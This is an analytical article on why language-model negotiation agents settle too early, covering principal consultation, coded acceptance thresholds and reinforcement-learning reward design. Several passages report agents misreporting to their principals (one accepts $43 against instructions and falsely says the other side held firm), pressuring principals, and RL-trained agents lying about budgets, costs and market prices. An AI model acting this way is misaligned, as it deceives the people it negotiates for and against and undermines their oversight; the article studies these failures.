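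Agents with a principal earned 13.7% more on average than agents that only received the principal's private information in their prompts. They made 5.0 offers instead of 2.9, and conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. The published transcripts show a limit of 40 turns, so the agents without a principal evidently stopped well before the limit. This is some of the better evidence that bargaining for longer raises earnings, but the agents with a principal also opened more aggressively on average, which could account for part of the gain.

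The gain came more from firmness than from finding better trades. It was 35.8% in the sale of a single item and 25.9% when two players split $100, but close to zero in the two games where players divided several kinds of item.

Pan and colleagues limited what the principal could do to find out which part of the consultation mattered. A principal that answered every question with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" produced no gain. One that advised the agent before the talks and then became passive produced a gain of 7.0%, about half of the full gain. This is good evidence that better instructions help, because opening advice is much like a prompt that contains a strategy. The final approval step seems to have added little. In a follow-up with four of the models, the gain was 24.0% with the step and 22.5% without it.

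A principal simulated by a language model may have the same tendency to settle as the agent. In one game, two players were dividing three books, two hats and a ball. The agent wrongly told its principal that the other side's first proposal would give their side both hats and the ball, and asked whether to accept or look for something better. The principal noted in its private reasoning that further probing might improve the deal, but on turn 2 it told the agent to accept and "not prolong negotiations merely to test for marginal gains". The software then showed the principal the exact terms, which did not include the ball, and the principal refused them.

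Approval worked less well in another game, over how to split $100. The other side wanted $43. The principal told its agent to offer $42, and to accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent agreed, but accepted $43 without making the offer and reported that the other side had held firm. The principal approved the deal after seeing the correct terms and a false account of how the agent had got them.

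In 14.3% of runs, agents misled or pressured their principals in ways like these. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and letting the principal read the negotiation did not change how often it happened. Agents also sometimes told the other side that a flexible preference was a fixed demand. They did this in 2.9% of runs without a principal and 17.4% of runs with one, so agents can turn a target in their instructions into an ultimatum.

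Even so, consulting a model usually helped. GPT-5.6 Terra earned 9.6% more when it consulted another copy of itself, so the adviser doesn't have to be the stronger model. The gain did depend on the adviser, though. In the $100 game, three agent models gained 24.9% on average when Terra was the principal they consulted and 10.8% when it was Claude Sonnet 5, and the smaller gain could be chance. The principal's instructions may also have made it more willing to settle, because they said that missing a flexible target wasn't enough reason to reject a deal. Asking a model for advice is therefore worthwhile, but its approval is a weak safeguard against early settlement.

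### Blocking acceptances in code

The strictest correction takes the final decision away from the model. When the agent issues the command to accept, a program outside the model compares the price with a threshold. If the price is below the threshold, the program blocks the acceptance and prompts the agent to make a counter-offer.

The threshold should fall as the rounds run out. One simple formula is

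threshold = floor + (target − floor) × (1 − ((t − 1)/(T − 1))²)

where t is the current round and T the round budget. It starts at the target and ends at the floor, and most of the drop comes late. (The rule R in the freight tournament had the opposite shape and gave up most of its demand early.) With enough records of past offers, the workshop could instead work backwards from the last round, as in the example of five random offers.

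Suppose the workshop sets a floor of $40 and a target of $70. Customer A would pay up to $100 and customer B up to $62, but the workshop doesn't know either limit. The table also shows a stricter schedule, with a floor of $65 and a target of $90.

| Round | Threshold | Stricter threshold | A's offer | B's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70.0 | $90.0 | $45 | $45 |
| 2 | $69.6 | $89.7 | $55 | $50 |
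| 3 | $68.5 | $88.8 | $60 | $53 |
| 4 | $66.7 | $87.2 | $64 | $55 |
| 5 | $64.1 | $85.1 | $67 | $57 |
| 6 | $60.7 | $82.3 | $70 | $58 |
| 7 | $56.7 | $78.9 | $73 | $59 |
| 8 | $51.9 | $74.9 | $76 | $60 |
| 9 | $46.3 | $70.2 | $78 | $61 |
| 10 | $40.0 | $65.0 | $80 | $62 |

Without a schedule, an agent that accepts the first $55 offer earns $15 from either customer. With the first schedule, it sells to A at $67 in round 5, earning $27, and to B at $59 in round 7, earning $19.

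Under the stricter schedule, A pays $76 in round 8, a gain of $36. But B never offers $65, so the talks end without a deal, despite a bargaining zone from $40 to $62. The stricter schedule earns more overall only if more than about 68% of customers are like A. An owner who forgets the lost sales could easily set the threshold too high.

Impatient customers are a problem even for the first schedule. After each customer offers $55, the program makes the agent refuse three times. If one customer in ten leaves after each refusal, the agent averages $19.70 from customers like A, which is still more than $15, but only $13.90 from customers like B. If customers are this impatient, the workshop should lower the threshold, particularly in the early rounds.

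The most similar method that has been tested is OG-Narrator, from 2024, in which code sets the buyer's offers and a language model only writes the messages. The offers rise in equal steps from half of the buyer's budget to all of it. In the lamp example, the customer would start at $50 and end at $100. Hakimov and colleagues report that its inventors found it substantially improved both deal rates and profits.

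Oh and colleagues got much worse results when they tested it on AgoraBench. With a single product and a DeepSeek-v3.2 seller, only 36.2% of the talks ended in a deal, and the average MERIT score was 0.997, well below the 1.58 for the ordinary prompt. They blame the rigid schedule, which didn't adjust to the seller's patience. DeepSeek often left early, while talks with a more patient Gemini seller continued until they reached an impasse.

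However, the deals that did close were very good. The averages make sense only if failed talks scored about zero, and on that assumption OG-Narrator averaged about 2.75 per deal, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary prompt and 1.81 for the MERIT prompt. Some of this gap may arise because only the easier negotiations closed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which closed 67.1% and 76.7% of their talks, OG-Narrator had the best average of the three methods even after counting the failures. So a rule in code can raise the average score despite losing some deals, but only if it doesn't lose too many.

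Unlike OG-Narrator, which sets the offers, an acceptance rule lets the model make its own. If the program blocks the agent from accepting $55, the agent can still offer to sell at $55 and the customer can accept, so the program has to check the agent's offers against the threshold too. It should also hold back the message that goes with a blocked acceptance, or the customer will read "We have a deal" when there isn't one.

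The program shouldn't give the agent the threshold, because the agent may reveal it. The agent may not need the reservation value either. In the follow-up by Pan and colleagues, agents gained about as much when only the principal saw the private information (24.0%) as when the agent saw it too (24.2%). A regular customer could still work out the schedule from experience and wait for round 10, so the workshop should vary it.

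### A checklist for deployment

1. Work out the reservation value, including any outside option, and estimate what each extra round costs. If delay is expensive or the other side often leaves, quick acceptance may be the right policy.
2. Test the agent before changing anything. Block a sample of its acceptances in simulation and compare the average payoffs. If blocking doesn't raise them, the agent may be conceding too fast in its offers, and a stricter acceptance rule won't fix that.
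3. Remove any statement that a profitable deal is always better than no deal. Add a target, the number of rounds left and a request for one counter-offer, then repeat the test.
4. Turn on reasoning if its cost is small compared with the surplus at stake. For a weaker model, try a planning scaffold as well.
5. Calculate payoffs in code, and block every offer or acceptance worse than the reservation value. This is safe as long as the reservation value is right.
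6. Add a falling threshold only if the agent still accepts too soon. Start with a low one, and test it against customers with narrow bargaining zones and customers who leave.
7. For large deals, ask a person to approve the terms. Show them the exact offer and the full record of offers from the software's log, because the agent's own summary may be wrong.
8. After launch, switch the threshold off in a random tenth of negotiations. Compare the average payoff with and without it, counting every failed negotiation at the value of the outside option, and lower the threshold if it isn't earning more.

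## Changing the behaviour with further training

Further training can change a model's habits, whereas prompts and acceptance rules only work around them. The usual method is reinforcement learning, with the payoff from a complete negotiation as the reward. Small models trained this way have earned higher payoffs than much larger models without this training, mostly by making more demanding opening offers and conceding less. It is less clear that they learned to accept at the right time, and some learned to mislead the other side.

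### Training on the payoff

The model plays many complete negotiations. After each one, a program scores the final terms against the model's private values, such as the most its owner would pay. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, because a program can check the score without a human judging how well the model bargained.

The agent receives a single score for the whole negotiation. Over thousands of games, it more often makes good opening offers and refuses offers when refusal usually leads to a better price. In principle this corrects early settlement, because an agent that maximises its average payoff accepts an offer only when continuing is worth less. But it learns the value of continuing from its training opponents, so it will learn the wrong threshold for accepting if they are unusually weak, or if the score misstates the loss from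 failed talks.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with the reward

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price. The program keeps the result between −1 and 1. Failed talks score 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the game ends with a score of −1.

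The table applies this reward to the customer's agent in the lamp example, where the lamp costs the workshop $40 to make.

| What the customer's agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Buys at $55 with a budget of $100 | 0.75 |
| Buys at $85 with a budget of $100 | 0.25 |
| Walks away with a budget of $100 | 0 |
| Buys at $45 with a budget of $30 | −1 |
| Walks away with a budget of $30 | 0 |

From the first three rows, the agent learns to refuse $85 if its chance of then getting $55 is greater than one in three. From the last two, it learns to walk away when no good deal exists, which it couldn't learn from the reward that gave loss-making deals and walk-aways the same score. But the penalty doesn't distinguish small losses from large ones. The seller never goes below its cost, so every deal without a bargaining zone scores exactly −1.

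Dividing by the size of the bargaining zone has the less obvious drawback that it can favour offers that save less money on average. Suppose half of all workshops can make the lamp for $40 and the other half for $90, and the customer's agent can make only one offer. Offering $40 succeeds half the time and saves $30 on average, while offering $90 always succeeds but saves only $10. The $90 offer earns a higher average reward, 0.58 against 0.50, because a $10 saving counts as a perfect result with the expensive workshops. A developer can avoid this by dividing by an amount the agent already knows, such as its budget.

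### How a buyer learned to hold out

Liu and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both buyer and seller, but trained only the buyer. The two bargained over 802 Amazon products, with up to six rounds per negotiation. Training ran for 60 steps of 512 negotiations each, about 31,000 in total.

The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 steps, it learned to open much lower, and its share of the surplus rose. From step 12 to step 20, it went too far. Sellers walked away, the deal rate fell to its lowest point and the talks grew longer. The average reward stopped rising because the zero rewards from failed talks offset the high rewards from a few excellent deals.

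From step 20 to step 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered. Its opening offers then fell again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90% and the buyer kept more of the surplus.

Liu and colleagues say that talks also lengthened in this last phase, and they credit the buyer's persuasive skill. Their breakdown only weakly supports this. Where a deal was possible, talks were longest around step 20 and later levelled off at a shorter length. The buyer may only have learned which offers this particular seller would accept. Sending the same offers with plain messages would show how much the persuasion added.

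In games where no deal was possible, training raised the buyer's average reward from −0.438 to nearly zero. Each of these games scores either 0 or −1, so the untrained buyer must have overpaid or broken a rule in about 44% of them, while the trained buyer almost never did. The trained buyer still talked for longer in these games than in the others, apparently looking for a deal before giving up.

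One of the test products was a cologne that cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer had a budget of $56. The untrained buyer offered $50, then $56, which it told the seller was its maximum. The trained buyer offered $10, $25 and then $30, and the final price gave it 79% of the surplus. The seller accepted the buyer's offer in both cases, so the improvement in this example came from the buyer's offers, not from better decisions about when to accept.

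The researchers then tested the buyer on 128 new products, against the seller from training and against GPT-5.4, which it had never met.

| Buyer | Deals with familiar seller | Surplus share in those deals | Average reward | Deals with GPT-5.4 seller | Reported reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.766 | 75.0% | 0.408 |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 73.4% | 23.9% | 0.013 | 60.5% | −0.274 |
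| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.402 | 91.4% | 0.182 |

With the new seller, the trained buyer lost far more deals than GPT-5.4 but still earned more on average. The size of its lead is uncertain because the paper gives 0.408 as both its average reward and its surplus share per deal, and those figures should differ when a quarter of the talks fail. If 0.408 is the share per deal, the average including failures is about 0.31, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5.4. On those figures, GPT-5.4's softer approach would be better only if each failed purchase cost the owner a further 85% of the surplus, or $51 in the lamp example. A failed purchase could cost that much if a factory needed a part the next day, but probably not if the item were a lamp.

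The trained buyer also did worse when the familiar seller begged for a higher price. Its deal rate fell from 92% to 77%, and its surplus share from 84% to 70%. GPT-5.4's surplus share fell only from 44% to 42%, although Liu and colleagues say that begging exposes "artificial empathy" in general-purpose models.

### Making agreement depend on the payoff

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, applied a similar method, called SocialRL, to six games. They trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for each game, rewarding it only with a score from 0 to 1 at the end. For the two price-bargaining games, the model first imitated example negotiations. The average score across the six games rose from 0.389 to 0.619, close to GPT-4.1's 0.625 but below GPT-5.5's 0.708.

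Before further training, the model conceded quickly. In one price negotiation, its target price was $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at $209 and accepted $275. After training, it opened at $150, refused an offer of $250 and paid $190.

The calendar game gives the clearest evidence about acceptance. An agent tries to arrange a meeting with someone whose preferred times differ from its principal's. The principal's best available slot scores 1, while the worst slot and failing to arrange a meeting both score 0.

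| Result | Before calendar training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting arranged | 92% | 74% |
| Best slot for the principal | 16% | 38% |
| Score of zero | 63% | 35% |

Before calendar training, 8% of games ended without a meeting, so the agent must have accepted the worst slot in about 55% of games. Afterwards, 26% ended without a meeting, and the agent accepted the worst slot in about 9%. The agent had already trained on a price-bargaining game before the calendar training, but it scored about the same as the untrained model (0.27 against 0.30). After calendar training its average score was 0.54, even though fewer games ended in a meeting. These results are good evidence that the agent had been agreeing too readily, although it may also have learned to propose better times.

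The scoring understates the harm that refusal can do. A principal who badly needs the meeting would rather have the worst slot than none, and for them the extra failures could outweigh the better times.

In DealOrNoDeal, the game of dividing books, hats and balls, training made the agent agree more often. The payoff-trained agent failed to reach a deal in 0.5% of games, compared with 4.5% for a version that had only imitated example games. Games in which it scored zero fell from 4.7% to 2.5%. Its average score was 0.656, up from 0.583 for the untrained model. Training reduced agreement in the calendar game, where deals were often worthless, but raised it in DealOrNoDeal, where most deals were worth having. In about 2% of DealOrNoDeal games, the trained agent still agreed to a division that gave it nothing.

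Training also raised explicit rejections from at most 3% of actions to about 14% in DealOrNoDeal and 20% in a job-offer game. The job-offer talks still became shorter, falling from 4.6 turns to 3.8, even though the agent gave in less easily and won its preferred workplace in about 70% of its agreements instead of 39%.

Hua and colleagues say the untrained model often treated agreement as valuable in itself, which is the completion-bias hypothesis, but their results don't establish this. In one of the price games, the untrained buyer opened at 96% of its limit and revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its first messages. This looks more like poor bargaining skill than completion bias.

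The results of training agents on one game and testing them on another also count against a single general bias. Training on the calendar game lowered the agent's score from 0.318 to 0.167 in a price game and from 0.479 to 0.311 in the job-offer game, whereas removing a general bias should have raised both. Training on either price game did raise the score in the other, from 0.174 to 0.491 in one direction and from 0.318 to 0.502 in the other. The agents seem to have learned skills for a particular kind of negotiation, so a developer should train on the kind the agent will face.

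### How penalties could bring early settlement back

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers from four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model. The sellers negotiated contracts with 7 to 10 issues for up to 12 rounds, under the reward

r = outcome − 0.05 × m − 0.05 × max(0, n − 9)/3

The outcome ranges from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and is −0.3 if the talks fail. The variable m is the fraction of the seller's turns with formatting errors, and n is the number of rounds used.

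A penalty of 0.3 for failing has the same effect as a bonus of 0.3 for closing, because only the difference between the two outcomes matters. This reward therefore contains a completion bias by design. If we treat the lamp's $60 surplus as the full scale, the bonus is worth $18. Without the bonus, the workshop's agent should refuse $55 whenever its chance of getting $70 later is above 50%. The bonus raises that threshold to 69%. The agent would also sell a $40 lamp for as little as $22 to avoid ending without a deal.

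The penalty for long talks is much milder. It starts after round 9 and costs about $1 a round on the same scale, so it would change only close decisions late in the talks. A larger charge from the first round could teach the agent to settle early even when delay costs little. In the lamp example, holding out for $70 gains only $9 on average over accepting $55, because one refusal in five loses the sale. If holding out takes four more rounds, any charge above $2.25 a round makes $55 the better choice, which is correct only if delay really costs that much.

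Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers show no clear sign of this. The researchers tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers it hadn't met in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The table compares the untrained models with versions trained at the second of three learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model. The score is the outcome part of the reward. Each round has two turns, so the limit is 24 turns.

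| Model size | Score | Deal rate | Turns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 → 0.460 | 93.9% → 94.8% | 11.9 → 11.9 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 → 0.518 | 99.7% → 100% | 12.2 → 11.4 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 → 0.601 | 100% → 99.9% | 11.8 → 11.2 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 → 0.623 | 100% → 100% | 10.3 → 7.3 |

Before training, the larger models already reached a deal in almost every game, so the penalty for failing to reach one could have little effect. Talks usually ended after five or six rounds, well before the length penalty began. The largest model finished sooner after training, but it also earned more. It named contract terms in its first message in 99.7% of games, up from 26.0%, and finishing quickly after a strong opening can be good bargaining.

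But the study can't show that the penalties were harmless, because it had no comparison models trained without them and didn't test whether refusing the final offer would have led to a better result. The closing bonus would have more influence on a weaker model, or in a game where talks often fail.

The study also shows that training can make a model too reluctant to settle. At the highest learning rate, the smallest model's overall score rose to 0.473, but its deal rate fell to 87.6%. In its failed talks, it repeated much the same refusal for all 12 rounds, despite the penalties. Its gain came entirely from talks with GPT-5.6-Terra, in which it scored 0.112 more than the untrained model. Against Claude Sonnet 5 it scored 0.012 less, a difference that could be due to chance. Both training buyers were GPT models, so it had probably learned to exploit habits that GPT models share. Testing it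 only against GPT-5.6-Terra would not have revealed that it failed to improve against Claude Sonnet 5.

New kinds of contract were also harder. The researchers tested eight trained sellers on used-car contracts, which they had left out of the training, and only two clearly beat their untrained versions. But with 128 negotiations per seller, the test could easily have missed a small gain.

### When another buyer is available

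A seller risks less by refusing an offer when someone else might buy. Liu, Chen and colleagues, several of whom had trained the cologne buyer, studied this situation next in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026). They trained a seller that faces three buyers in separate conversations. In their published example, the seller can send up to three messages to each buyer but only seven in all, so it can't bargain fully with everyone. One buyer has a low budget, one a medium budget and one a high one. All three open at 25–30% of the list price, so the seller can learn almost nothing from the first offers about which buyer has which budget.

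The reward is the seller's profit divided by the profit from a sale at list price, capped at 1. Failed talks score 0, and a sale below cost scores −1. The seller has both its cost and the list price, so this reward avoids the distortion of dividing by the width of a hidden bargaining zone.

During the first 12 training steps, the seller mainly learned to stop offering or accepting prices below cost. That error fell from about 25% of games to 0.5%. From step 12 to step 30, it learned to close deals. Its deal rate rose from about 46% to 62%, but it contacted fewer buyers and sold near cost to whichever buyer was nearest to agreeing. It learned to look for the best buyer only after step 30. By step 72, 97% of its sales went to the buyer with the highest budget, up from 56%. Its share of the list-price profit in completed deals reached 68%.

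The middle phase looks a lot like early settlement, although the reward gave no bonus for closing. When most talks fail, any profitable deal beats the usual score of zero, so learning to close brings the quickest improvement. Learning to pass up a small profit for a larger one takes longer. A developer who stopped at step 30 because the deal rate had improved would have deployed an agent that settled for very little. Bergemann and colleagues' models also closed more deals at worse prices after reinforcement learning. Their training may have stopped at a similar stage, but the weaknesses in their reward could also explain this result.

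The simulated market made searching easier than it often is in practice. Buyers waited while the seller talked to someone else, and their offers stayed open. If the workshop keeps a customer who has offered $55 waiting while it approaches two others, that customer may buy elsewhere. The seller should accept sooner when there is that risk, but a seller trained in this market wouldn't have learned to.

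### The cost in honesty

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training agents on financial payoff made them better traders but also more dishonest. Published transcripts from the other studies suggest how this can happen. The trained buyer of the cologne said it could "go no higher" than $30 when its budget was $56. The trained seller in the multi-buyer market said it couldn't go below the list price of $34.99 when its cost was $18.75. Both rewards depend only on the final terms and a few rules, so training reinforces lies that improve the price.

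Models can bluff even without further training. The untrained cologne seller claimed it couldn't go below $30, nearly $7 above its cost. A model can also learn to invent facts from the examples it imitates. In SocialRL's second-hand price game, buyers had no information about comparable prices. The buyer referred to the market in 3.7% of its messages before training and 29.6% after it had imitated example negotiations. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that some of these references were fabricated. Training on payoffs then moved the buyer towards phrases such as "final offer".

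The same training also stopped buyers from revealing their budgets, which is an improvement. An owner wants an agent to keep the reservation value private, and the agent can do that without lying. The workshop's agent can decline to say what the lamp costs to make, but it would be lying if it said that the lamp costs $65 or that another shop sells the same one for $90.

None of these rewards penalises false statements. A developer could add a penalty, but a price check can't detect a lie written in ordinary language. Another model would have to read the messages and compare them with the agent's private information. Its mistakes would affect the training, and the reward would no longer depend only on facts that a program can check. The penalty would probably also reduce the agent's profit, since some of its gains may come from bluffing.

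### Which reward to use

No study here trained the same model with several different rewards, so the evidence for any one design is indirect. The best-supported design scores a deal by what the owner gains, in money or as a fraction of an amount the agent knows. It scores failed talks at the value of the outside option, and every loss-making deal below that. The cologne buyer, trained with this kind of reward, learned to avoid impossible deals. The smaller model that Bergemann and colleagues trained became more likely to make them under a reward that treated a loss like a walk-away, though the two models also differed in size and role.

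The reward should include a bonus for closing only if the owner gains something from a deal beyond its price, and a penalty for each round only if delay harms the owner. If training stalls because the agent never reaches a deal, a temporary bonus may help it start reaching them, but the developer should remove the bonus before training ends.

The opponents in training should include models from several families, some opponents that rarely concede, and some that leave when refused. Some of the games should have no bargaining zone. Developers should decide when to stop training by measuring the average payoff, including failed talks, against opponents not used in training. They should also check a sample of messages for false claims.

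None of these studies blocked an agent's acceptances to find out whether refusing would have earned it more. Running that test before and after training would show whether the agent had learned when to accept or only how to make better offers. If the trained agent still earns more when its acceptances are blocked, it needs more training or a rule in code that controls when it can accept.
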